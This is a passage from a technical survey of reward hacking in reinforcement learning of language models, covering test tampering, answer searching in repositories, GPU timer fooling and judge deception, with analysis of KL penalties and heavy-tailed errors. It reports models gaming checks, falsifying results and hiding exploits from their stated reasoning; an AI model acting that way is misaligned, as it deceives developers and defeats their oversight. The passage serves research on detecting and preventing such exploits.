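The examples affected both which exploit the model learned and how often it used one. Seeded Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the check. Qwen2.5-3B, which had found its exploit without examples, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. In another experiment, the researchers gave three small models 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Exploitation began later with 5% than with the higher proportions. Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploit rate of about 80% with all three proportions, whereas Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19% with the lowest and about 50% with the others.

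Hu and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps on a harder set of problems, drawn from the programming-contest collection CodeContests. The test program had known weaknesses that let a submission stop the tests early, fake a comparison or falsify the report. A separate, stricter program, which played no part in the reward, checked whether each submission worked.

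In one set of runs, which had no KL penalty, the prompt described these weaknesses, so the models did not need to discover the exploits themselves. The training pass rate rose for all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero, so almost every pass was an exploit. Prompts that forbade exploits delayed them and made them somewhat less common, but did not prevent them.

In the other runs, the prompt did not mention exploits. The models were instead trained on nearly 47,000 synthetic documents about testing, which described the exploits as misaligned behaviour, and then on ordinary instruction data. Exploits still emerged in all four models. The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, was much too weak to matter. A pass earned 4 points, while raising an exploit's probability from 10⁻⁵ to 1 would add a penalty of about 0.12. GRPO rescales the reward, but not by enough to offset that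 difference.

The published counts probably understate how common exploits are. The strict program caught the three known exploits but missed answers copied from the test cases, and these answers make up most of the two Qwen models' strict passes. Counting exploits from the models' stated reasoning would have missed even more. In the seeded runs, the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the Qwen models' confirmed exploits and nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's and Gemma-3-12B's.

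### Lists in place of rules

Helff and colleagues give the model descriptions of some trains, tell it which ones go east, and ask it to state a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". Their weak checker only tests whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a plain list of the eastbound trains also passes. The researchers detect such lists by renaming all the trains and cars and checking the answer again. A list then fails because it uses the old names, while a real rule still works.

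Two copies of Olmo-3-7B trained for about 500 steps, one with the weak checker and one with the renaming check. With the weak checker, the training reward and the reward under the renaming check rose together until around step 250. The training reward then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. If every pass earned the full 10 points, that would correspond to exploits in about 35% of attempts. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The runs probably had no KL penalty, because they followed the default Olmo 3 recipe and the Olmo team reportedly uses none on tasks of this kind. The comparison is clean, but it consists of one pair of runs.

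The researchers also gave 1,000 tasks, 250 at each difficulty level, to models that other developers had already trained. For two of OpenAI's smaller models, exploitation depended strongly on difficulty. The exploit share can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Difficulty | GPT-5 nano: real rules | GPT-5 nano: lists | GPT-5 nano: exploit share | GPT-5 mini (high effort): real rules | GPT-5 mini: lists | GPT-5 mini: exploit share |
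|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Easy | 74% | 37 | 17% | 100% | 1 | 0.4% |
| Medium | 12% | 147 | 83% | 74% | 23 | 11% |
| Hard | 3% | 184 | 96% | 44% | 59 | 35% |

On harder tasks, GPT-5 nano found fewer rules and wrote more lists. The drop in correct answers alone would have sharply raised the share of passes that were exploits. If the model had written lists as often on the hard tasks as on the easy ones, about 15% of the time, exploits would still have made up 83% of its passes.

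Helff and colleagues report 40 lists in the easier half of the levels and 458 in the harder half, across all models. GPT-5 nano wrote about three-quarters of them, so the pooled count mainly describes one model, but GPT-5 mini also wrote more lists on the harder levels. Difficulty alone doesn't produce this pattern. Models that had not gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as GPT-4o and the Ministral family, wrote no lists, even though they solved very few of the hard tasks. The researchers had to presume the training method for OpenAI's models. Olmo-3-32B also wrote no lists, while Olmo-3.1-32B, which had more of this training, wrote 13.

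### Scale, difficulty, seeding or the type of exploit

Model size explains little of the difference between these results. Zhang found no growth in exploits in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the clearest takeovers occurred in larger models. But in *Countdown-Code*, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit without seeding, while the 7-billion-parameter model of the same series did not. With seeding, the larger Qwen model exploited much more than most small ones. In the rule-finding tasks, the full GPT-5 wrote only four lists, while GPT-5 nano wrote 368. Nobody has trained models of different sizes on the same naturally flawed test suite for long enough to isolate the effect of size.

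Problem difficulty is a better-supported explanation. The contest problems were so hard that almost no honest attempts passed, so training had little besides exploits to reinforce. Zhang's Qwen model, by contrast, passed about half of its attempts. Difficulty could also explain why Llama-3.1-8B did not adopt the exploit in the number puzzles, even after seeding, but did adopt one on the contest problems. It could improve honestly at the puzzles but had hardly any honest successes to reinforce on the contest problems. However, the two experiments also differ in other ways, including how the models learned about the exploits.

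Long tasks may be worse than short ones for a related reason. Zhang cites Zhao and colleagues (2026), who found that for agents working over many steps, the gap between results on visible and withheld checks widened by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size.

Seeding makes an exploit easier to discover. A model that reproduced the *Countdown-Code* examples faithfully would exploit in 1.2% of attempts, which is more than enough for training to find the behaviour on every task. But two models in that experiment and the Olmo model in the rule-finding experiment began exploiting without seeding, so it isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either, as the seeded Llama model shows.

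The type of exploit fits the results best, consistent with Li and colleagues' hypothesis that exploits spread when many tasks share them. Disabling the check works on every number puzzle, a list works on every train task, and tampering with the test program works on every contest problem, but a wrong MBPP program usually passes only on the exercise it was written for. If the hypothesis is right, exploits should also become more common during training on a naturally flawed test suite when one trick, such as returning the visible examples, passes most of its tests. No published experiment on code has varied only how many tasks an exploit works on, so difficulty and seeding could still explain part of the difference.

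### Searching for answers that are not there

Exploits also persist after training. Gui tested eight released models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, on 20 repair tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects. Each model attempted each task three times with the same tools. Gui removed later versions from the project history, blocked the network and allowed the agents only to read files, so there was no answer for them to find.

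Nearly every model looked for one anyway. The agents usually tried to solve the problem honestly first and started searching when they got stuck. They looked for later versions in the project history, then in the version-control software's internal storage, and finally across the rest of the disk. One model reasoned explicitly that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the repository. When its searches failed, it went back to working on the problem.

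The attempts clustered on the harder tasks. Gui measured difficulty by how much the reward varied between attempts, reasoning that a model at the edge of its ability sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Seven of the eight models searched for the answer on an LLVM task with a reward standard deviation of 1.025, two did so on a task with 0.698, and none did on a task with 0.642. This measure counts a task as hard only if models sometimes solve it. A task that every attempt fails would count as neither easy nor hard, so the results don't show what the models do on tasks they can't solve.

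Gui thinks the models learned to search as a shortcut in environments that did leak their answers. That is plausible, especially as models behaved differently under identical instructions. But Gui did not test the same models before and after reinforcement learning, and an agent might also search the disk because searching is often useful. On one task, repairing a build system, every model inspected the installed packages, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering. That was the only task on which Claude Opus 4.8 showed any of the listed behaviours.

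A single base rate for an exploit, such as 10⁻⁵, hides large differences between tasks, because exploits are more likely on tasks where honest solutions are less likely. Both changes raise the ratio of exploits to honest solutions on hard tasks, as happened with GPT-5 nano.

The base rate also depends on previous training. When developers continue training a released model, that model becomes the reference policy. Suppose it tries to recover the answer in 30% of its attempts at hard repairs, and the new environment leaks the answer. Making the exploit certain then takes only ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, so at β = 0.1 the KL penalty is 0.12. This would do almost nothing to discourage the exploit, since the reference policy already tries it often. Gui's data don't give a per-run rate to use in place of the 30%, because they record only whether a behaviour occurred at least once in three runs. A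 behaviour with a 20% chance per run would be recorded about half the time.

Examples in a model's context can raise its exploit rate without any training. Hu and colleagues showed other models ten passing submissions from one of their exploiting agents, then asked them to solve different problems. Confirmed exploits made up 84.9% of the submissions from Claude Opus 4.7 and 76.5% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The rates were near zero when the examples came from agents trained with only the seeding or only the reinforcement learning. A coding agent that starts in a repository full of tampered tests may therefore exploit far more often than the same agent in a clean one.

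A newer model can be better or worse than its predecessor in this respect. Claude Opus 5 copied exploits much less often than Claude Opus 4.7, and Gui thinks that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users reported in earlier ones. But in the second half of Gui's tasks, Kimi K3 showed the listed behaviours on four tasks, while the older Kimi K2.7 Code showed them on only one, the build-system repair.

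### What developers report from their own training

Laboratories have been finding exploits in their training environments for some time. *Countdown-Code* cites two papers from 2025 as evidence that models tampered with tests in production training: *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* by Baker and colleagues, and *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Hu and colleagues took their three exploits and the wording of their prompts from the MacDiarmid paper. According to Hu and colleagues, that paper found that reinforcement learning can bring out exploits a model already knows about from earlier training.

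In the Maco-RL run, agents had to add features to existing software, and some recovered the finished code from build leftovers, stray copies of the source or package caches. The tasks were difficult, and in an initial screening another model failed all eight attempts on 83% of them. Because honest successes were so rare, agents had recovered the code in over two-fifths of rewarded attempts, even though they did so in only one-eighth of all attempts. The developers removed the leaks they found and protected the test files. They don't give an exploit rate for the beginning of the run, so we can't tell from these figures whether training made the behaviour more common.

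Xiaomi had also seen exploits in early experiments, and *MiMo-V2.6* describes several measures against them. The developers added examples of corrected behaviour to an earlier stage of training and cleaned the environments. They then had an agent search for remaining exploits, repaired what it found and repeated the search until the agent found none. During training, a grading agent set the reward of every confirmed exploit to zero. With these measures and no KL term in the loss, confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training.

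This shows that exploits can stay uncommon without a KL penalty, but it isn't evidence about what training does to exploits that earn a reward. At a rate just under 2%, a training step of about 25,000 attempts could still include nearly 500 confirmed exploits. The dedicated agent found many exploits that had not appeared in earlier training runs, which suggests that the exploits a policy has used so far are a poor guide to the ones available.

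The figure also depends on what the grader counted as an exploit. It cancelled the reward when it could confirm that an agent had relied on a leaked or outside answer, which excluded less blatant behaviour. In a comparison run without the grader, separate audits found that policies increasingly suppressed errors, loosened validation and added speculative code to try to satisfy unseen tests. A count of confirmed exploits could miss such an increase.

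Outside evidence gives further reason for caution. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, one of the models Gui tested, searched for answers on several tasks, including an FFmpeg decoder task and two LLVM tasks. Gui also cites a post by the evaluation company Vals AI titled "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer". If the title refers to the environments Xiaomi trained on, it conflicts with Xiaomi's report that its search agent could no longer find a working exploit in any of them.

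Such flaws are also common in public training sets. According to Zhang, an audit by Rajan (2026) of two widely used collections of software repairs found that between 25% and 28.5% of the tasks it examined accepted at least one wrong solution. Gui mentions an analysis by the software company Cursor, which found that one leading model had recovered the existing fix rather than working it out in most of the benchmark tasks it passed.

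### More exploits at the same reward

When training worsens exploitation, it does so by making exploits more frequent. For seeded Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attempts with exploits rose from almost zero to 85%, and no exploit earned more than the reward for one pass.

A takeover by a pass-or-fail exploit also involves a large KL divergence from the reference policy. If that model started with exploits in 1.2% of its attempts, the same rate as in its examples, then reaching 85% took at least 3.3 nats and could add at most 0.84 to the average reward, or about 0.25 points per nat. The Pareto policy at the start of this section gains more than 100,000 points per nat. The theorem's policies stay very close to the reference policy and are hard to detect in a sample of transcripts, where a pass-or-fail takeover is easy to see.

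Exploits can become worse without changing the reward. Gui rates searching the whole disk as more severe than looking at later versions in the project history, because it departs further from what an engineer could legitimately do. When Hu and colleagues passed code along a chain of agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro's justifications for one exploit became more frequent and more persuasive. In both cases, the proxy error stays at 1.

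The cap on the reward guarantees this result, so it isn't evidence about exploits in general. All the growth measured here occurred under rewards with a fixed maximum. Under such rewards, an agent whose exploit already works on every task gains nothing from a more extreme version, but it would gain if larger errors earned larger rewards.

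## Do uncapped rewards, such as program speed, produce heavy-tailed errors?

When developers pay an agent for speed, a larger error can earn a larger reward. The best-documented cases involve kernels for graphics processors (GPUs). The agent gets a working program and has to write a faster one that computes the same results. If the results match, the reward is often the speedup,

reward = old running time / new running time.

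When the reward is the speedup, a program that takes half as long earns 2, and one that takes a hundredth as long earns 100. Many projects use KernelBench, a collection of 250 program-optimization tasks written with the PyTorch library.

### Hiding work from the clock

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on KernelBench with speedup as the reward. A GPU can run several queues of instructions, called streams, at the same time, but KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. The model learned to put its calculations on other streams, so the timer stopped while the GPU was still working.

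If a program hides a fraction f of its work from the timer, its apparent speedup grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Hiding 90% of the work makes the program look 10 times faster, and hiding 99.9% makes it look 1,000 times faster. In practice the apparent speedup has a ceiling, because even an empty measurement takes some time. If the old program takes 10 milliseconds and an empty measurement takes 5 microseconds, the apparent speedup can't exceed 2,000. Below the ceiling, the tail depends on how often the measured time comes close to zero. If the fraction of work that exploiting programs leave visible is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chance of a false factor above x is 1/x, an even heavier tail than the 1/x² in the earlier Pareto examples.

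Other exploits reach the ceiling directly or remove it. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a program that used a feature for recording GPU work and replaying it later. The program calculated the correct answer during the recording step but left the recording empty, so the timed replays had nothing to do. Some agents replaced the function that reports the elapsed time, which lets a program report any time at all.

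The exploits in *CUDA-L1* produced large errors but were not rare. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 generated programs used the stream exploit, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. If 18 is the mean and the other 168 programs averaged about 3, the exploiting programs averaged nearly 50. The proxy error for such a program is therefore close to 50, compared with 1 for a pass-or-fail exploit. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a public post reporting that a program from an earlier system, the AI CUDA Engineer, had a claimed 150-fold speedup but actually ran three times slower than the original.

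Lin and colleagues counted exploits by type as AI agents optimised programs for their benchmark. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The most common exploit was calculating at lower precision than the task required (6.4% of submissions), followed by tampering with functions such as the timer (3.3%), using hidden streams (2.5%) and reusing answers (1.6%). The agents were not being trained with reinforcement learning, so these rates are closer to base rates than to the rates that training on the exploits would produce.

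### Reward against log rarity

A tail is heavy if reward keeps growing faster than log rarity. The two most common exploits in the NVIDIA data are similarly rare, at 2.7 nats for lower precision and 3.4 for tampering. But lower precision speeds up a program by a limited factor, while tampering with the timer can produce a reported speedup of a million. Two exploits are too few to establish a heavy tail, and Lin and colleagues don't publish the size of each false speedup. There is still a general reason to expect a heavy tail when the agent can write the number that determines its reward.

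Suppose the false timer returns a number such as 0.001, and each further zero after the decimal point is a hundred times less likely under the reference policy. Each zero also multiplies the reward by 10, so the reward has a Pareto tail of 1/x². If each zero is a thousand times less likely, the tail is 1/x³, which is still heavy. For an exponential tail with a mean of 1, a reward of 10,000 would have to be e^9,000 times less likely than one of 1,000, and no ordinary language model assigns one more zero so low a probability. The agent could also get an extreme reward with only a few characters by writing 1e-300.

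A KL penalty is almost useless against such an exploit. Suppose the reference policy installs a false timer once in 100,000 attempts, and the speedups it reports have the 1/x² tail. A speedup above a million then has a base rate of 10⁻¹⁷. A policy that reports such a speedup once in 1,000 attempts has a KL divergence of only about 0.03 nats from the reference policy, yet its average reward is higher by at least 1,000. This is very close to the catastrophic Goodhart construction. The similarity holds until the reward reaches the largest number the scoring program can represent, around 10^308 in the usual format, or until the program rejects the value as implausible.

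Not every uncapped score produces heavy-tailed errors. In the boat-racing game, each lap of the lagoon adds roughly the same number of points. If the reference policy begins another lap with probability 0.9, the chance of n laps is 0.9^n, so the reward and the negative log of that chance both grow in proportion to n. This gives an exponential tail, the borderline case, where a large enough KL coefficient still works. The exploit's documented gain over human players was also modest.

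Under the same assumption, profit from a flaw in a simulated market has an exponential tail if each use adds a fixed sum and a Pareto tail if each use doubles the account. A coding agent can make the exponential tail much heavier by writing a loop that uses the flaw a billion times. Among research-engineering metrics, a score that divides by a network's training time has the same weakness as kernel speed. If the score instead subtracts the network's prediction error from a starting value, it can't exceed that value, because the usual error measures can't fall below zero.

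### Genuine speedups are uneven too

After repairing the flaws they knew of, the *CUDA-L1* developers still reported some very large speedups.

| Speedup over 250 tasks | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reinforcement learning stage | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 48.3 |
| Final model | 1.17 | 1.42 | 2.25 | 3.12 | 120 |

One program out of 250 accounts for 15% of the final model's total speedup. If the tail were exponential and matched the median and upper quartile, the largest of 250 speedups would be around 7. A Pareto tail from the upper quartile to the maximum has an exponent of about 1, but this estimate is very rough because it relies on a single maximum.

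Some large speedups are legitimate. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by a full one, and the reference program treats both matrices as full. The trained model scaled the rows of the full matrix instead, which is 64 times faster. So true utility may also be heavy-tailed, in which case Corollary 1 doesn't predict what happens to it.

But these figures combine results from 250 tasks, and a policy can't choose which task it gets. The 120-fold speedup may come from a task with a very inefficient starting program, where most competent attempts would do nearly as well. Theorem 3 requires a heavy tail across the attempts the policy could make. Differences between tasks don't produce one, and neither does a randomly faulty clock.

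*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the relevant distribution. An untrained model with 1.7 billion parameters made 4,096 attempts at each of 878 program-optimisation problems. A simulated processor measured the running times, which removed timing noise. Of these attempts, 74.4% were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster than the input program, and 2.1% were correct and faster. On a typical problem, the best of 1,024 attempts was somewhat less than twice as fast as the input. If 2.1% of attempts at each problem beat the input and their speedups had a 1/x² tail, the best would typically be about five times as fast. This suggests that genuine speedups on a single problem have a thinner tail, but the evidence is weak because the 2.1% is an average over very different problems.

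The same experiment shows that a model trained on an uncapped reward doesn't always learn to earn high rewards. With GRPO and no KL penalty, the model learned to copy the input program, which always earns exactly 1. More than 98% of its attempts were correct, but almost none were faster than the input. A related algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation had the same result. Ramasubramanian and colleagues' own method, TailRL, reached an average reward of 2.92 from the same starting point by giving more weight to rare, high-scoring attempts. If agents could fool the timer, TailRL would presumably amplify rare exploits for the same reason.

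Hardware also limits genuine speed. For each task, Lin and colleagues estimate the shortest possible running time from the amount of arithmetic, the amount of data to move and the chip's peak rates. Some programs in their data are more than 10 times faster than the PyTorch version and still more than 10 times slower than this limit, so a genuine hundredfold speedup is conceivable for those tasks, but a million-fold speedup is not. Only an exploit can score far above what the hardware allows, though a score of 50 could come from either an exploit or a genuine program.

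SOL-ExecBench therefore treats a running time below the estimated limit as a reason for an audit. The estimate is based on the shapes of the data, not their values, so a program that takes advantage of repeated or structured data, as the diagonal-matrix program does, could legitimately beat it. Conversely, an exploit whose running time stays above the limit would not trigger an audit.

### What a cap costs

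Most developers of kernel-writing models don't use the raw speedup as the reward. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) caps the speedup at 3 so that rare timing errors don't produce huge rewards. *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the square of the logarithm, capped at 4. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) passes the speedup through an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) takes the logarithm without a cap, but uses the reward to guide a search, not to train a model.

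CUDA Agent has only four reward levels. An incorrect program gets −1 and a correct one gets 1. The reward rises to 2 if the program takes at least 5% less time than PyTorch's ordinary mode, and to 3 if it also beats PyTorch's compiler by that margin. The table shows the reward for a correct program under each scheme, assuming that the program beats every baseline by the same factor and that the hardware allows at most a tenfold speedup.

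| Reward scheme | 1.2 times faster | 3 times | 10 times | Falsely 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | 1.2 | 3 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* | 0.18 | 1.10 | 2.30 | 13.8 |
| *Dr. Kernel* | 2.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *AMDKernelVault* | 1.43 | 2.34 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Tehrani and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CUDA Agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SOL-ExecBench | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1 | audit |

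Rewarding the logarithm of the speedup turns a Pareto tail into an exponential one. If the chance of a speedup above x is 1/x², the chance that its logarithm exceeds y is e^(−2y). A KL penalty can then limit the exploit, but only if its coefficient β is above 0.5, which is 50 times the value in *AMDKernelVault*. Squaring the logarithm makes the tail heavy again, with a probability of about e^(−2√y), so the recipe that does this needs its cap to avoid a heavy tail. Even with the cap, a false fourfold speedup earns 1.5 more than an honest program that is no faster. A coefficient of 0.01 would not keep such an exploit in the minority at any realistic base rate, according to the takeover condition.

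*CUDA-L1* caps its rewards, but the cap may be much looser than intended. It subtracts the mean reward, divides by the standard deviation and clips the result at 1.5. The paper justifies this number on the grounds that a 1.5-fold speedup is already a significant achievement, but after the division, 1.5 is a number of standard deviations. For the 250 speedups from before the reinforcement learning stage, the standard deviation is at least 3.0, because the 48.3-fold program alone contributes that much. Clipping would then begin at a speedup of about 5.8. A single exploit with an apparent speedup of 1,000 would raise that threshold to about 100. GRPO then standardises the clipped rewards, so a lone exploit can still get close to the highest possible score, although clipping makes the honest attempts in its group easier to tell apart.

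Capping the reward doesn't necessarily make programs slower. Dai and colleagues trained one version of their agent with the four-level reward and another with the raw speedup over PyTorch's compiler as the reward.

| Reward in training | Correct | Faster than the compiler | Average speedup over the compiler (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four levels | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |
| Raw speedup | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |

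The four-level reward led to faster programs than the raw reward did, even though it stops rising once a program beats both baselines by 5%. Dai and colleagues attribute the raw reward's weaker result to outliers and to easy tasks, which yield large speedups and dominate that reward. They don't attribute it to exploits, and they describe several protections for the timer. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that an uncapped reward can be a poor training signal even without exploits.

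Other results show that limiting the reward for speed has some drawbacks. *AMDKernelVault* describes two genuine programs with speedups of 5.18 and 9.13 that both earned the maximum reward of 2.9, so the model had no incentive to prefer the faster one. When Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5, the share of correct programs rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, but average speed relative to PyTorch's compiler rose only from 0.73 to 0.81. They attribute the small speed gain partly to their reward, which gave little weight to speed. They also point out that the trained model solved more of the hard tasks, where speedups are smaller.

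How much developers lose by capping the reward depends on what they value. If they value the time a program saves, they lose relatively little, because a fourfold speedup already saves 75% of the original time and a 120-fold speedup saves 99%. The heavy tail in kernel rewards comes largely from the choice to divide by the new time. Rewarding the fraction of time saved instead, 1 − new time / old time, would keep every reward below 1 and still favour the faster program.

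For Kwa and colleagues' trading agent, by contrast, the size of a loss matters. Suppose a strategy gains 1 in 99 trades out of 100 and loses 1,000 in the other, for an average loss of about 9 per trade. Clipping rewards at −1 would introduce a proxy error of 999 on each losing trade. The strategy would then appear to gain 0.98 per trade, and training would favour it over a safe strategy that earns 0.5.

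### How to measure the tail

None of these kernel papers fits a tail to its rewards under the reference policy, and such a fit is hard to find elsewhere. To measure the proxy error, researchers would sample many programs from the reference policy for each task and score them with the original, flawed timer, without a cap. A second, protected timer would measure each program's true speedup, and the error would be the first speedup minus the second. The analysis has to treat each task separately, or at least rescale the tasks before pooling them, because pooling can create a heavy tail that no single task has.

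The Hill estimator is a standard tool for the next step. It takes the k largest values in a sample, x₁ to x_k, and compares them with the next largest, x_(k+1):

H = (1/k) · Σ ln( xᵢ / x_(k+1) ).

If the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x^α, then 1/H estimates α, where H is the average natural logarithm of the k largest errors after dividing each by the (k+1)th largest. Suppose the five largest errors are 80, 40, 20, 16 and 12, and the sixth is 10. Then H is about 0.96, and the estimate of α is about 1.04. Its standard error is roughly α/√k, or 0.47 here, so a useful estimate needs far more than five extreme values.

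The estimate also depends on k, so analysts usually plot it for many values of k and look for a range where it stays level. If the tail is exponential, the estimate keeps rising as the threshold moves outward. Tails such as e^(−√x) are heavy, but the estimate drifts upward for them as well, so the Hill estimator alone can't rule out a heavy tail. Plotting each reward against its log rarity helps distinguish the two cases, because the curve bends upward for any heavy tail and stays straight for an exponential one.

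The largest value is less informative, though it can reveal an extreme case. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with 10,000 from a heavy-tailed one with α = 1.5. The normal draws span less than 10, while the heavy-tailed sample includes values around 400.

This measurement takes many attempts when exploits are rare. At a base rate of 10⁻⁵, collecting 100 examples takes about 10 million attempts. Ramasubramanian and colleagues' 3.6 million attempts would yield about 36 examples spread over 878 problems, even if the exploit worked on all of them. Sampling from a policy that has already learned the exploit takes fewer attempts. Weighting each attempt by π₀(y)/π(y), the ratio of its probabilities under the reference policy and the trained one, then estimates how often the reference policy would produce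 each error. In long trajectories these weights vary enormously, so a few attempts can dominate the estimate. The estimate also misses any exploit that the trained policy never uses.

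## Do LLM judges and rubric graders have heavy-tailed errors?

Developers use an LLM judge to grade attempts at tasks that have no test suite or running time to measure, such as giving sound medical advice or explaining a code change well. An agent can mislead the judge, but it can't score above the top of the judge's scale.

### From verdicts to a score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual calculation. Each task comes with a rubric, in which every criterion has a weight. A positive weight marks something the answer should do, and a negative weight marks something it should avoid. The judge decides whether each criterion holds, and the score is

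U = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight,

where negative weights count without their minus signs. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the rubric for the date-function repair has four criteria: the fix corrects the leap-year rule for all dates (weight 5), the agent adds tests for other dates (3), the agent explains the cause of the bug (2), and the fix special-cases particular dates (−5). The special-cased fix deserves a score of 0, but a confident write-up could mislead the judge about one criterion after another.

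| What the judge gets wrong | Score of the special-cased fix |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Accepts a false explanation of the bug | 0.13 |
| Also believes that the fix works for all dates | 0.47 |
| Also overlooks the special-casing | 0.80 |
| Also counts the two quoted dates as new tests | 1 |

If the grader's score and true utility both range from 0 to 1, the error can't exceed 1, so it is light-tailed. The same limit applies to a pass-or-fail test, but an exploit there either works or doesn't. With a rubric, a small deception raises the score slightly and a larger one raises it more, so training can reach a large error through a series of smaller ones.

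A learned reward model has no such cap, because it is trained only to score preferred texts higher than rejected ones. Its errors could therefore be effectively heavy-tailed.

### Two reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two learned reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts that the chat model Llama 7B-chat had written.

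The smaller model's rewards for random tokens were close to a normal distribution. Starling's were ambiguous, with a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier. On the chat model's texts, Starling's rewards also looked roughly normal. The Hill estimate never settled, and a plot against an exponential distribution bent in the direction that indicates a light tail. The result on the chat model's texts matters more because nobody uses a source of random tokens as a reference policy.

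A sample of 16,000 texts has only a 15% chance of including an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁵. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring text directly, with an algorithm related to those that find jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training). The best sequence they found had a reward of 2.24, but its log probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.026 in average reward. (The paper prints the chat model's average reward as 0.33, which would make the gain 0.019. The stated gain fits an average of −0.33.)

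That is a very small gain for 13.35 nats. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could write only answers from the top one in 630,000, which would raise its average reward by nearly five standard deviations if rewards were normally distributed.

But the search maximised reward without regard to probability, so it was likely to end in gibberish. It could easily have missed an ordinary-looking phrase with the same reward and a log probability of −20, which would have been a far better exploit. Kwa and colleagues also note that a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, a light-tailed error. The measurements are good evidence that these two models had no obvious heavy tail. They are weak evidence about newer reward models, and neither model was an LLM judge with a rubric.

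### When "heavy tail" means a crowd at the top

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates reward tails in order to use an imperfect reward model to choose the best of many answers to a prompt. It argues that one should trust the model's ranking less when the tail is heavy, but it defines "heavy" differently from Kwa and colleagues.

They scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and model the probability that a reward is within u of the maximum as about u^(1/κ). In this model, the tail is heavy when κ is large.

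| κ | Answers scoring above 0.9 | Average reward | Most that any policy could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001% | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.83 | 0.17 |

A heavy tail in this sense means that many answers score near the top of the scale, which leaves little reward to gain, whereas a heavy tail in the theorem's sense means that a policy can gain any amount of reward. The paper's introduction associates heavy tails with "substantial headroom for exploration", which doesn't fit the paper's own definition.

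Both approaches use a Hill estimator, but on different quantities. Suppose the three highest rewards for a prompt are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96, and the next is 0.90. Hsu and colleagues apply the estimator to the shortfalls of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10, which gives κ = 1.6. Applying it to the rewards themselves, as was done for the speed-ups, gives a Pareto exponent of about 12, which would be a very thin Pareto tail.

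κ also depends on the assumed maximum, and the reward models in their experiments have no natural maximum. Doubling the assumed maximum would give κ = 0.07 for the same four answers. Their estimates varied widely across 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers each. These estimates are useful for deciding how to select answers, but they don't show whether rare errors grow faster than their log rarity.

The advice itself makes sense for rubrics. When most answers score close to 1, small mistakes by the judge decide which one comes first.

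### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how training a model against a judge affects the judge's mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, changing only the judge between runs, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded answers from a test set but did not affect the reward. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

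Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. They then calculated the weighted share of these credits that all three panel members rejected.

| New credits that the whole panel rejected | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, start to end of training | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong judge, range during training | 15–21% | 19–28% |

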